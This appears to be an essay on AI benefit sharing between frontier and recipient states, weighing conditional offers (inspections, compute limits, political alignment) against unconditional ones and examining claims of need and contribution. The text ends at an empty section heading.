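# Conditional and unconditional sharing of AI's benefits: justice, safety and coercion

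## What AI benefit sharing is and the two reasons given for it

AI benefit sharing is the deliberate effort to widen international access to the economic and social gains of artificial intelligence beyond what markets alone would provide. Governments, United Nations bodies and leading AI companies have all endorsed it in some form. They disagree about its purpose, and the disagreement matters most when the benefits come with conditions.

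Suppose a wealthy country hosts one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its government offers to subsidise a poor country's use of such a model so that hospitals and software firms there can afford it. In return, the poor country must let inspectors into its data centres and keep the computing power it uses for training AI below an agreed cap. If it refuses, it gets no subsidy. An official in the wealthy country might defend the subsidy on the ground that people everywhere deserve a share of what AI produces, and defend the inspections and the cap on the ground that they lower the chance of a catastrophe that would cross borders. The official may well believe both. But if the people of the poor country deserve the share, it is odd that they should lose it because their government refused the inspections.

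The wealthy country in this case is a *frontier state*, which hosts developers of the most capable AI systems. The United States and China are the main examples. The poor country is the *recipient state*. The offer is *conditional sharing* because the subsidy starts or continues only if the recipient does, accepts or joins something. *Unconditional sharing* would not depend on the recipient's policies, conduct or memberships. The inspections and the cap, or *compute limit*, are *safety conditions*, which are meant to lower the risk of catastrophe from AI.

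### A disputed definition

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. This definition does not mention fairness or safety. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) includes both, defining benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Under this definition, giving a dangerous model to every government that asked would not count as benefit sharing. Ruling out such transfers may be sensible policy, but doing so by definition settles part of what the two camps are arguing about.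 The GovAI definition is more useful because it leaves that argument open.

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object that "sharing" can describe an arrangement that keeps the recipient dependent, and that talk of "benefits" leaves out the extraction from which the profits partly came. They have a point, since saying that a frontier state "shares" its gains implies that the gains were its own to begin with.

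Deliberate sharing may not be needed at all, as Dennis and colleagues accept. By the time of the GovAI report, people in over 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and prices were falling fast. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate monthly use of a leading model then cost about $18, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though those prices will have dated quickly. Missing infrastructure is a more persistent obstacle. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. More recently, a UN panel warned that AI may worsen global inequality as adoption and investment proceed unevenly, according to The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026).

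Not every country needs the newest models, either. The UN's scientific panel on AI advised in November 2026 that countries can also adapt open models or build narrower systems, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The better these alternatives are, the less a country gives up by refusing an offer like the one above.

### What states and companies can share

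Dennis and colleagues group the ways of sharing AI's benefits by stage of AI production: the inputs, the finished systems, and the money the systems earn.

The inputs, or development resources, are computing power ("compute"), data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. For example, participants at a UN-backed summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). How easily a provider can take an input back depends on its form. If the recipient rents compute through the cloud, the provider can reduce it or switch it off at will. Chips in a warehouse abroad are much harder to retrieve, and nobody can withdraw a dataset others have copied or a skill an engineer has learned.

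Access to finished systems usually runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. A government can subsidise the fees, or a company can charge less in poorer countries, and either can end the arrangement quickly. With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone can download and run it. Dennis and colleagues note that once copies circulate widely, restricting their use or recalling them becomes practically impossible, even if a safety problem comes to light.

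Financial proceeds are the simplest benefit to share, but they may be the hardest to persuade anyone to give up. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, which may have nothing to do with AI. They keep what they have received, but future payments depend on donors keeping their promises, and the record of such promises is poor. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

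These things also depend on each other. Chips are of little use without electricity and engineers, and a subsidised API doesn't help a village without an internet connection. In the interview *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024), Manning said that spreading frontier chips equally around the world would probably not serve everyone, since not every country wants to train a frontier system from scratch.

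A frontier state that wants a recipient to keep to its conditions will prefer to share benefits it can easily withdraw. A health ministry about to build its clinics' software on a foreign model will want access that is hard to withdraw, because suddenly losing it could leave the ministry more exposed than if it had never accepted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres sided with the recipients in July 2026 when he called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. He was opening the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

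### From three motives to two rationales

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. The first is inclusive growth. AI could raise incomes and improve public services in poorer countries, but it could also erode the advantage many of them have in labour-intensive work. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, and covers what frontier states hope to gain for themselves or for international cooperation.

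The GovAI paper describes growth and self-determination as "altruistic" motives. Altruism means giving away what one is entitled to keep, but many advocates of sharing think AI's benefits are owed to others as a matter of justice. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) defends this stronger view. It argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who made no direct contribution to them. Satisfying this claim requires that people are actually able to enjoy the goods or services, beyond having a theoretical opportunity to do so. The paper calls the claim largely "mechanism agnostic", because free access, affordable market prices or redistributed profits could each satisfy it. The *justice rationale* is that frontier states and companies should share AI's benefits because other people have a claim to them.

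Growth and self-determination can conflict even within the justice rationale. In the case of the subsidised model, the subsidy supports growth. If the recipient had no plans to train large models, the compute limit may have no effect on its growth for years, yet still take away a decision that it would otherwise have made for itself.

The geopolitical motive is more of a mixture. Dennis and colleagues list four aims under it:

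- getting states to adopt international safety standards, for instance by making access depend on them;
- easing the race to build powerful AI, by making it less costly to lose;
- strengthening defences that protect everyone, such as those against cyberattacks and pandemics;
- building strategic partnerships, which win a frontier state allies and its companies customers.

Safety standards, a slower race and common defences all reduce a shared danger. Together they make up the *safety rationale*, the argument that frontier states should share AI's benefits because doing so makes the world safer. Strategic partnerships fit neither rationale, because they serve one state's advantage over its rivals. They also make conditions harder to judge, since a frontier state can present a term as a precaution when it protects that state's own industry. For example, Dennis and colleagues mention agreements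 that would stop a recipient from developing competing models, and to an outsider such a ban could look much like a compute limit.

The safety rationale does not always require conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives both a moral reason for global sharing and a more self-interested one, which is that misuse of AI in poorer countries might threaten rich ones too, much as failures of biosafety do. A rich country persuaded by the second reason could give away better defences and ask for nothing in return. Sharing becomes conditional when it is part of a bargain. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and conflict, argues that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support "unless access is part of the same bargain." This is a plausible forecast of what governments would sign, but it leaves open whether they would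 then keep their side.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A frontier state can also share power, which is easy to confuse with sharing benefits. Sharing power shifts the balance of power between provider and recipient, whereas sharing benefits leaves it roughly unchanged. For example, subsidised, monitored use of a model is a benefit, while an unmonitored copy of its weights, or a veto over whether its developer may release the next model, is power. Some cases are less clear, such as a very large payment that the provider can never take back, which starts to look like power as well.

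One reason to keep them apart is that different states would want different things in return for a deal. A state with little or no AI industry might accept a compute limit in return for a subsidy. A rival with a large AI programme would probably hold out for some control over the technology, because by stopping it would give up the means to protect itself if the other side later broke its word, and a subsidy would not make up for that.

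The distinction also affects what recipients ask for. Guterres has called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", as quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and the governments losing power want more than cheaper software. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports their call for a larger part in writing the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2024 UN count which found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat a say in governance as separate from the claim to material benefits, though they think people probably have a right to that say too. So a frontier state could in principle meet the material claim in full and still give recipients no say.

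### Where the rationales agree and where they part

People who favour sharing AI's benefits for reasons of justice and those who favour it for reasons of safety can support many of the same policies. Both have reason to fund internet cables and medical or farming tools that are of little use as weapons. Proposals often appeal to both rationales: *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a single body that would bring AI to underserved groups and also offer membership as a reward for joining a safety regime. But the rationales can support different terms and different recipients, because one concerns who has a claim to the benefits and the other concerns how receiving them will affect what a state does. Suppose that a poor state refuses inspection. Its people are as poor as before, so whatever claim they had seems to stand, but giving the state the benefits anyway would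 weaken every other state's reason to let inspectors in. If a poor state has no data centres worth inspecting, attaching conditions adds almost no safety, though its people may have the strongest claim of all. A middle-income state with an ambitious and careless AI programme has a weaker claim on grounds of need, but a conditional offer could reduce risk a great deal.

The offer of a subsidised model in return for inspections and a compute limit raises several separate questions. Which terms in real proposals are conditions, and which are features of what is being offered? Does anyone owe the benefits to the recipient's people, and on what grounds? If someone does, is it coercive to withhold them until the recipient complies, and could the deal be unjust even if the recipient signs it gladly? How are the conditions supposed to reduce risk, did similar bargains over other technologies reduce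 it, and how much safety would remain if frontier states asked for nothing in return? Finally, could some of the benefits be guaranteed unconditionally while the rest still give governments a reason to cooperate?

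## What counts as a condition, in proposals and in practice

The offer of a subsidised model would contain other terms besides the inspections and the compute limit. The model might refuse to help anyone design a pathogen. The health ministry might still have to pay a small fee, and the subsidy might go only to countries below a certain income. All these terms limit what somebody gets, but only the inspections and the compute limit give the frontier state a say in how the recipient runs its affairs.

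### Telling conditions from other terms

A term of an offer is a condition if it meets three criteria. The recipient can choose whether to meet the term, the provider will withhold or withdraw the benefit if the recipient does not, and the provider could supply the benefit without the term. The inspections meet all three criteria. A requirement for a reliable electricity supply fails the third, because a data centre cannot run without one.

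A *built-in safeguard* is a protection that is part of what is shared, and it requires nothing from the recipient's government. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the model will refuse them in every country, regardless of which AI treaties that country has signed. The recipient gets a product with slightly fewer uses, and changing its policies won't remove the restriction.

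Safeguards can turn into conditions when the provider keeps control of them. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that mechanisms on exported chips could prevent certain risky uses. A mechanism that blocks those uses for every buyer is a built-in safeguard, but it would also enforce a condition if the exporter could use it to switch the chip off because the buyer's government had left a treaty. Similarly, a developer of a hosted model that closes the account of someone writing malware is applying a rule to that user, but if it cut off the whole country because the police had failed to prosecute, it would be imposing a condition on the state.

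How far a provider can rely on safeguards depends on what it shares. A developer can maintain them in a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, users can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A donor cannot build safeguards into money, so one who worries about how it will be used would have more reason to attach conditions.

A *price* is harder to separate from a condition, since the provider withholds the benefit from anyone who doesn't pay. But a price compensates the provider and then leaves the buyer free, whereas a condition governs what the buyer does. A deal between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025 contained both. According to the White House, the UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security rules closer to American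 ones, with protections against passing American technology on to others. The investment was a price, while the change to its rules was a condition that will go on restricting the UAE long after the investment is complete.

A *targeting rule* picks recipients by facts that the provider is not trying to change. For example, limiting a fund to low-income countries is a targeting rule because the provider is not trying to get other countries to become poor. Type of government is less clear. Admitting only today's democracies would be a targeting rule, but admitting any state that became a democracy would be a very demanding condition.

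### What recipients have to do

The conditions in AI proposals and programmes make six main kinds of demand:

- *Use rules* restrict what the recipient does with the benefit, for example by barring military use or resale.
- *Security standards* require it to protect chips or model weights from theft.
- *Audits* let outsiders check its data centres, models or records.
- *Compute limits* cap the computing power it may hold or use for training.
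- *Treaty membership* requires it to join an agreement or organisation, usually with further duties inside.
- *Political alignment* requires it to side with the provider, for instance by giving up a rival's equipment.

A single demand can be more than one kind of condition. In 2023 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware so that it could keep working with American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year. An American official could describe removing the Chinese equipment as a security standard, since it might leak secrets. The removal also took a customer away from a Chinese supplier. To tell which purpose matters more, one can ask whether the provider would accept Chinese equipment that was equally secure.

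O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, makes most of the six demands terms of treaty membership. Chips for Peace would be a club of states, with the United States and its democratic allies at its core. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and coordinate to keep high-risk systems from nonmembers. In return, poorer members could choose among subsidised model access, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running models, training for their own people, and cash. O'Keefe wants these states to help shape the package from the start.

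The duty to regulate would place little burden on a country with no frontier developers, because O'Keefe would let each member set its own policy on models without dangerous capabilities. The duty to exclude nonmembers could be a heavier burden. It might cover chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of risky models, so a member could not freely resell them to a neighbour outside the club. If that neighbour were the member's main trading partner, a rule against the spread of dangerous systems would also push the member into one political camp.

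The strictest compute limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

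A second cap, on hardware, backs up the limits on training. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2023, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size, running at half its peak speed in the low-precision arithmetic that the chips do fastest, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which training starts to need approval, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the level at which it is banned.

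These limits would affect many countries with no ambition to lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the banned amount, and gpt-oss-120B, also open, about five times. A recipient could keep using permitted existing models but could not train a new one on that scale. It also could not freely look for more efficient methods, because the agreement restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. However, the proposal would bind the United States and China to the same limits, unlike offers in which a frontier state restricts others but not itself.

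Political conditions are more prominent in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amodei calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and defend each other against hostile uses of AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States, which include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

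The ban on repression is a use rule for governments. Unlike most conditions, it protects the recipient's own people, so someone who supports sharing for reasons of justice might welcome it. Amodei argues that denying chips would keep the most powerful systems out of autocratic hands, but it would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to look for support from people without a commercial stake.

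The Oxford framework of December 2025 is less clear about what it would require. Adan and colleagues call for sharing "under conditions of safety", which could mean that the provider shares only things that are safe to share, or that the recipient must first adopt certain policies. Built-in safeguards might be enough on the first reading, but the second would make the sharing conditional. The framework also sets out prerequisites for readiness among "Global Majority" states (roughly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America), not all of which are conditions. A working power grid is a practical requirement, but a national AI law becomes a condition if the provider could deliver the benefit without it and chooses not to.

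### When conditions apply and who judges them

A provider can set conditions that a recipient must meet before it receives anything, or conditions for continued receipt. Entry conditions lose most of their effect once the recipient has something it can keep. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them, and therefore wants benefits that are useful to recipients but "robust to their defection".

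*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* illustrates the two kinds of condition with a proposed AI project run by the United States and its allies. The project could give users in participating states access to its frontier model through an API, which would let it enforce conditions on continued access. Alternatively, it could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each state, which would then serve local users. Because that organisation would have its own copy, the project would have to satisfy itself about security before the transfer.

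The "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 uses the word "conditional" in a different sense. It would place the most compute-intensive AI development under close oversight and require it to pause if the risks became unacceptable. The pause is conditional on the level of risk. A state could join such a treaty without receiving any benefits, and a conditional benefit-sharing scheme would not have to provide for a pause.

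Who judges compliance can matter as much as how a condition is worded, especially when the wording is vague. A provider that judges for itself can act quickly, but may be tempted to find violations when it wants to punish a recipient for something else. Giving the job to an international body reduces that danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that a new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could oversee both the transfer of the model and the licensed organisations.

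O'Keefe proposes that experts from a central organisation inspect members and that members evaluate each other. The most influential states would also use intelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement, sometimes beyond their own borders, to find and correct lapses. O'Keefe acknowledges that powerful states often play this part implicitly. A small member could therefore pass its inspection and still face pressure from the United States.

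Scher and colleagues would also give the two strongest AI powers formal authority. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each could make its own efforts to verify compliance. The council might later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties must consent. That is probably true, but a country without much power would have little say over a compute limit that applied to it.

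Amodei does not say who would decide whether a country met the coalition's standards. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs" but also have a duty to reject repression, and the two are hard to combine unless somebody can declare that a member has broken that duty. Without another procedure, the existing members would presumably decide, and the United States would have the most influence because it hosts most of the leading companies.

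### Extra benefits or ordinary trade

A state that refuses a condition may lose only something extra, such as a subsidy, or it may also lose the chance to buy what others can buy. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mostly concerns extras. It considers how the United States could use money, or monitored access to private cutting-edge models, to draw other states into a coalition on safe AI development. A state that declined would not get the money or access, but it could still buy chips and commercial AI services as before unless the United States took further action.

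The same post also considers sharing benefits to secure the American lead in AI, so that there is more time for safety work. The condition would serve safety only if the leader used the time that way. A recipient could keep its promise not to compete and find that the American companies had moved faster instead.

Chips for Peace would make ordinary trade conditional. Members that failed to comply would risk expulsion, which would cut them off from frontier hardware and software. States that never joined could face export controls from the start. Amodei likewise wants his proposed coalition to make it "less and less attractive to be outside it". Both proposals would therefore change the situation of a country that refused, as well as reward one that agreed. Whether that amounts to coercion depends partly on what the country was entitled to beforehand, which a later section discusses.

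Scher and colleagues go furthest. They would encourage states to join by offering security guarantees and AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but would allow economic sanctions if these were not enough. Sanctions can damage parts of an economy unrelated to AI. The coalition would also act to "sufficiently suppress" AI development elsewhere if that development posed a threat. Scher and colleagues propose such severe measures because a halt would fail if one country carried on. But this means the coalition would be offering benefits to win cooperation that it would otherwise try to compel.

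### American terms in practice

The most detailed attempt to put graded conditions on AI technology was the chip diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries fell in between and faced a national cap of about 50,000 advanced chips over several years, although orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips did not count towards it.

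A government in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export control and technology security policies with those of the United States. A company could get a much larger allowance, up to 320,000 chips over two years, by meeting strict security standards and reporting to the American authorities. These higher allowances were conditional, but the division into groups was mostly a targeting rule, because Washington chose the close allies itself and a country could not join them by meeting published standards. Nobody received a subsidy, so the rule was not benefit sharing in the sense used here, but it shows how a frontier state can attach conditions to ordinary purchases.

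The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, complaining that the rule reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. The published caps were gone, but many countries still faced conditions under older licensing requirements. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Under the diffusion rule, a government at least knew its cap and how to raise it, whereas under case-by-case licensing it has to negotiate and may not know in advance what will satisfy Washington.

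That uncertainty also makes it harder for outsiders to identify conditions. In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* appeared beside a headline about the United States relaxing chip curbs for the UAE after the UAE gave support in a conflict with Iran. A headline is weak evidence, and even if the order of events is right, it does not prove that the support was a condition. The United States may have rewarded the UAE for support it had already decided to give. The support was a condition only if the United States would otherwise have kept the curbs.

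American policy has since moved from rationing technology towards promoting it. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, invites groups of companies to offer other countries complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The Department of Commerce selects packages, which then become eligible for government loans, guarantees and other support. Companies must still comply with export controls and rules about end users. The government support is a benefit beyond ordinary trade, but its main condition is that the buyer choose American technology. In a plan published the same month, the White House promised exports "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", a condition closer to political alignment than to safety.

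Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025, also concerns alignment. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. The signatories agreed to cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from undue access or control by "countries of concern". The declaration is not legally binding, so a signatory that changes its mind faces no formal penalty. It might still expect to miss out on joint projects if it let a Chinese company run an important data centre.

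### Offers without stated conditions

China has said for decades that its foreign aid comes without political strings. O'Keefe anticipated in 2024 that Chips for Peace might have to compete with "more laissez-faire" offers of Chinese technology, and China now has an organisation through which it could make them. Twenty-nine states signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, report that a foreign ministry spokesman put the number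 of founding members at 38 three days later.

The official accounts of the agreement mention aims rather than tests that a member must pass. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), which draws on the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that WAICO's priority will be to help developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role in AI governance. Members remain free to work with third parties, and joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development.

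The word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that the organisation considers necessary. But by this description, WAICO does not make membership depend on audits, security standards or a compute limit, so it requires much less than Chips for Peace or the MIRI agreement. The description comes from China, which founded the organisation and has an interest in recruiting members. Members' obligations will depend on the WAICO agreement's provisions on membership and decision-making, and on how China uses its position as host.

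WAICO is still not entirely unconditional. If it reserves its training or technology for members, joining is a condition, even if an easy one to meet. China also generally does not give official aid to governments that recognise Taiwan, and this older condition may apply without appearing in any AI agreement. Beijing can promise to leave members free to deal with third parties, but it can't stop Washington from treating close cooperation with WAICO as a reason to refuse a chip licence.

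WAICO could also create dependence without imposing a formal duty. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software among WAICO's main functions. Common standards can make it easier to switch suppliers, but if they closely follow Chinese products, they can also make it expensive to buy from anyone else. Neither effect is a condition, because nobody withdraws a benefit when a member makes a different choice. A health ministry would still have to consider both.

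Open-weight models come closer to unconditional sharing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets almost anyone copy, change and sell the model. People can download it without their government having to join or accept anything. Meta's licence for Llama 2 was more restrictive. It prohibited certain uses and required the very largest technology companies to ask for permission, but those terms bind users, not their governments. A model released without conditions can still reflect its maker's politics. Chinese developers train their models to avoid topics that the Chinese authorities censor, and foreign users get that restriction too unless someone removes it.

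The UN's plans for building AI capacity rely mainly on targeting by need. In February 2026 Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. Such a fund would normally require grant recipients to account for the money. This is a modest condition, because it involves checking purchases such as a university's computers, not what the country's AI companies are training. Donors could add more demanding conditions by reserving their contributions for particular countries or projects.

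A treaty with strict safety rules can also leave benefits unconditional. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combines a worldwide limit on compute with an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI. That article commits the parties to work in good faith so that the benefits "are distributed globally". It does not restrict the benefits to members, so people in states outside the treaty could be included. The providers' obligation is weak, however, because a duty to collaborate in good faith does not specify how much anyone must give.

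The table compares the offers, counting what outsiders lose as part of the penalty.

| Offer | Condition | Judge | Penalty for refusal or breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace, by O'Keefe | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits and keep high-risk systems from nonmembers | Central organisation, other members and powerful states | Expulsion; loss of frontier hardware and software |
| MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues | Compute limits, inspections and research restrictions | Coalition authorities under a council led by the US and China | Loss of AI infrastructure; possible sanctions and suppression of AI development |
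| Democratic coalition, by Amodei | Safety standards, chip denial, mutual defence and no AI-powered repression | Unspecified; presumably existing members | Exclusion from shared benefits; adversaries also lose chip supplies |
| Oxford framework, by Adan and colleagues | "Conditions of safety", which may mean safeguards or duties | Depends on the sharing mechanism | Depends on the sharing mechanism |
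| US chip diffusion rule, abandoned in May 2025 | Security standards, reporting and policy alignment for higher allowances | US government | Lower cap on chip purchases |
| American AI Exports Program | Choice of American technology; compliance with export and end-user rules | US government | Loss of government-backed finance; possible refusal of export licences |
| Pax Silica | Alignment on secure supply chains | No formal judge | No formal penalty; possible loss of joint projects |
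| WAICO | Membership, where benefits go only to members | WAICO, under its founding agreement | Loss of members' benefits |
| Proposed UN fund | Proper use of grants, with targeting by need | Fund managers and donors | Loss of further grants |
| Global compute cap treaty of 2023 | None on the shared benefits | None for the benefits | No loss of benefits |

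## Whether the benefits are owed, and to whom

An employer may withhold a bonus from someone who misses a sales target, but not the wages that person earned last month, even if the two payments are the same size. The difference is why the money is due, and this also matters when a frontier state stops a subsidy because the recipient refused inspections.

Advocates of sharing argue that frontier states owe AI's benefits to others for five main reasons: some people badly need the benefits, many people helped to create them, nearly everyone bears the risks, some states would have to give up developing AI while others continue, and human rights law already promises everyone a share in scientific progress. These reasons differ on whether the claim belongs to a person or to a state, which matters because a safety condition demands something of a government, but its citizens may suffer the penalty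 if it doesn't comply.

### Need

About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If a rich country can spare these people serious illness or early death at modest cost to itself, then on most moral views it should. Even the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who denies that justice extends beyond the state, accepts "some minimal concern we owe to fellow human beings" who face starvation or easily preventable disease, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note.

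Gabriel and Kasirzadeh develop the argument from need in two ways. In the human rights version, people have a claim to the goods required for a minimally decent life, and the claim ends once they have them. The version based on beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. It holds that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Training a frontier model is expensive, but once the model exists, letting one more clinic use it is cheap. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh tell the story of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them for more than three generations to protect their business. Mothers and children died because the family kept the design secret to preserve its advantage over competitors.

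The two versions can lead to different conclusions about conditions. If the aim is simply to do the most good, a frontier state could cut off one small country whenever doing so made enough people elsewhere safer. A human right is supposed to protect people from that kind of trade-off. Patrick Lin, a philosopher interviewed in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), had a related worry about the principle in that title. He thought it implied reasoning that might justify severe harm to a small group for the sake of a net gain.

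The best objection to the argument from need is that it does not establish a claim to AI in particular. A village may benefit more from clean water or cash than from a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for most human rights, but reply that technology is often the best feasible way to help, partly because foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions. Their point about aid is fair, but AI loses this advantage if frontier states attach conditions to it too.

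A claim based on need belongs to the person in need, so a child with pneumonia keeps it even when the government refuses inspections. The claim still allows some conditions. A donor can require a health ministry to show that the subsidy reached its clinics, because this helps the patients. It can also refuse to supply something that would endanger other people, since a duty to treat pneumonia does not require handing over a model that can design pathogens.

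Many philosophers regard the duty to aid as *imperfect*, meaning that donors must help but have some choice about whom and how. A donor that can afford to help only one of two equally poor countries could therefore choose the one that accepts inspections, and the total amount of help would stay the same. But if both countries refused, this freedom would not entitle the donor to keep the money.

### Contribution

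The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign with more than 1,000 signatories, holds that AI "was trained on the labor of all" and rests on publicly funded research. Its supporters want everyone to receive a permanent, unconditional income as a dividend. Claims of this kind would apply even if nobody were poor.

In Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's more careful version of the argument, AI developers draw on knowledge built up over centuries by people in many countries, and on the present work of miners, teachers, power-station staff and taxpayers. People who contribute to a joint effort should get a fair return. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people do not usually owe anything for benefits they receive passively. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively gather knowledge and process it on an industrial scale to sell the results. A company could add that it has already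 paid through wages, taxes and purchases. That may be enough for some contributors, but most people whose writing went into training data received nothing.

It is harder to explain why the return should go to everyone. People without internet access have presumably written very little of the text on which companies train their models. Public research funding is also concentrated in rich countries. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning suggest that AI companies could contribute shares according to their use of publicly funded research, and give two American agencies as examples of funders. Taken alone, this reasoning would support paying American taxpayers before farmers in Malawi.

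Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so spreading the benefits widely is the best practical way to repay it. But when the broad pattern of contributions is clear, uncertainty about exact shares does not make them equal. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention the idea that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common. That would give the farmer a claim, but only to part of the value of the minerals and energy used in AI, which is probably a small part of AI revenue. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) reaches a more modest conclusion that is easier to defend. It argues that the country hosting a leading company does not have the only legitimate claim on its profits, since workers, data, supply chains and public research in many jurisdictions contribute to them.

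A debt for past contributions, whatever its size, does not depend on future obedience. If a country's people labelled training data in 2023, the debt for that work remains even if the country rejects a treaty in 2027. But the debt is for a fair return, not a particular product, so a frontier state could pay it in cash and still make access to its newest model conditional.

Some claims to AI's benefits belong to states, such as those based on state-funded research, and a government can use these in bargaining. It has less right to bargain with what companies owe its writers or miners. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has long criticised the international rule that lets whoever controls a territory sell its resources in the people's name. A ruler who gave up citizens' claims on AI in return for a security guarantee would be doing something similar.

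### Compensation for risk

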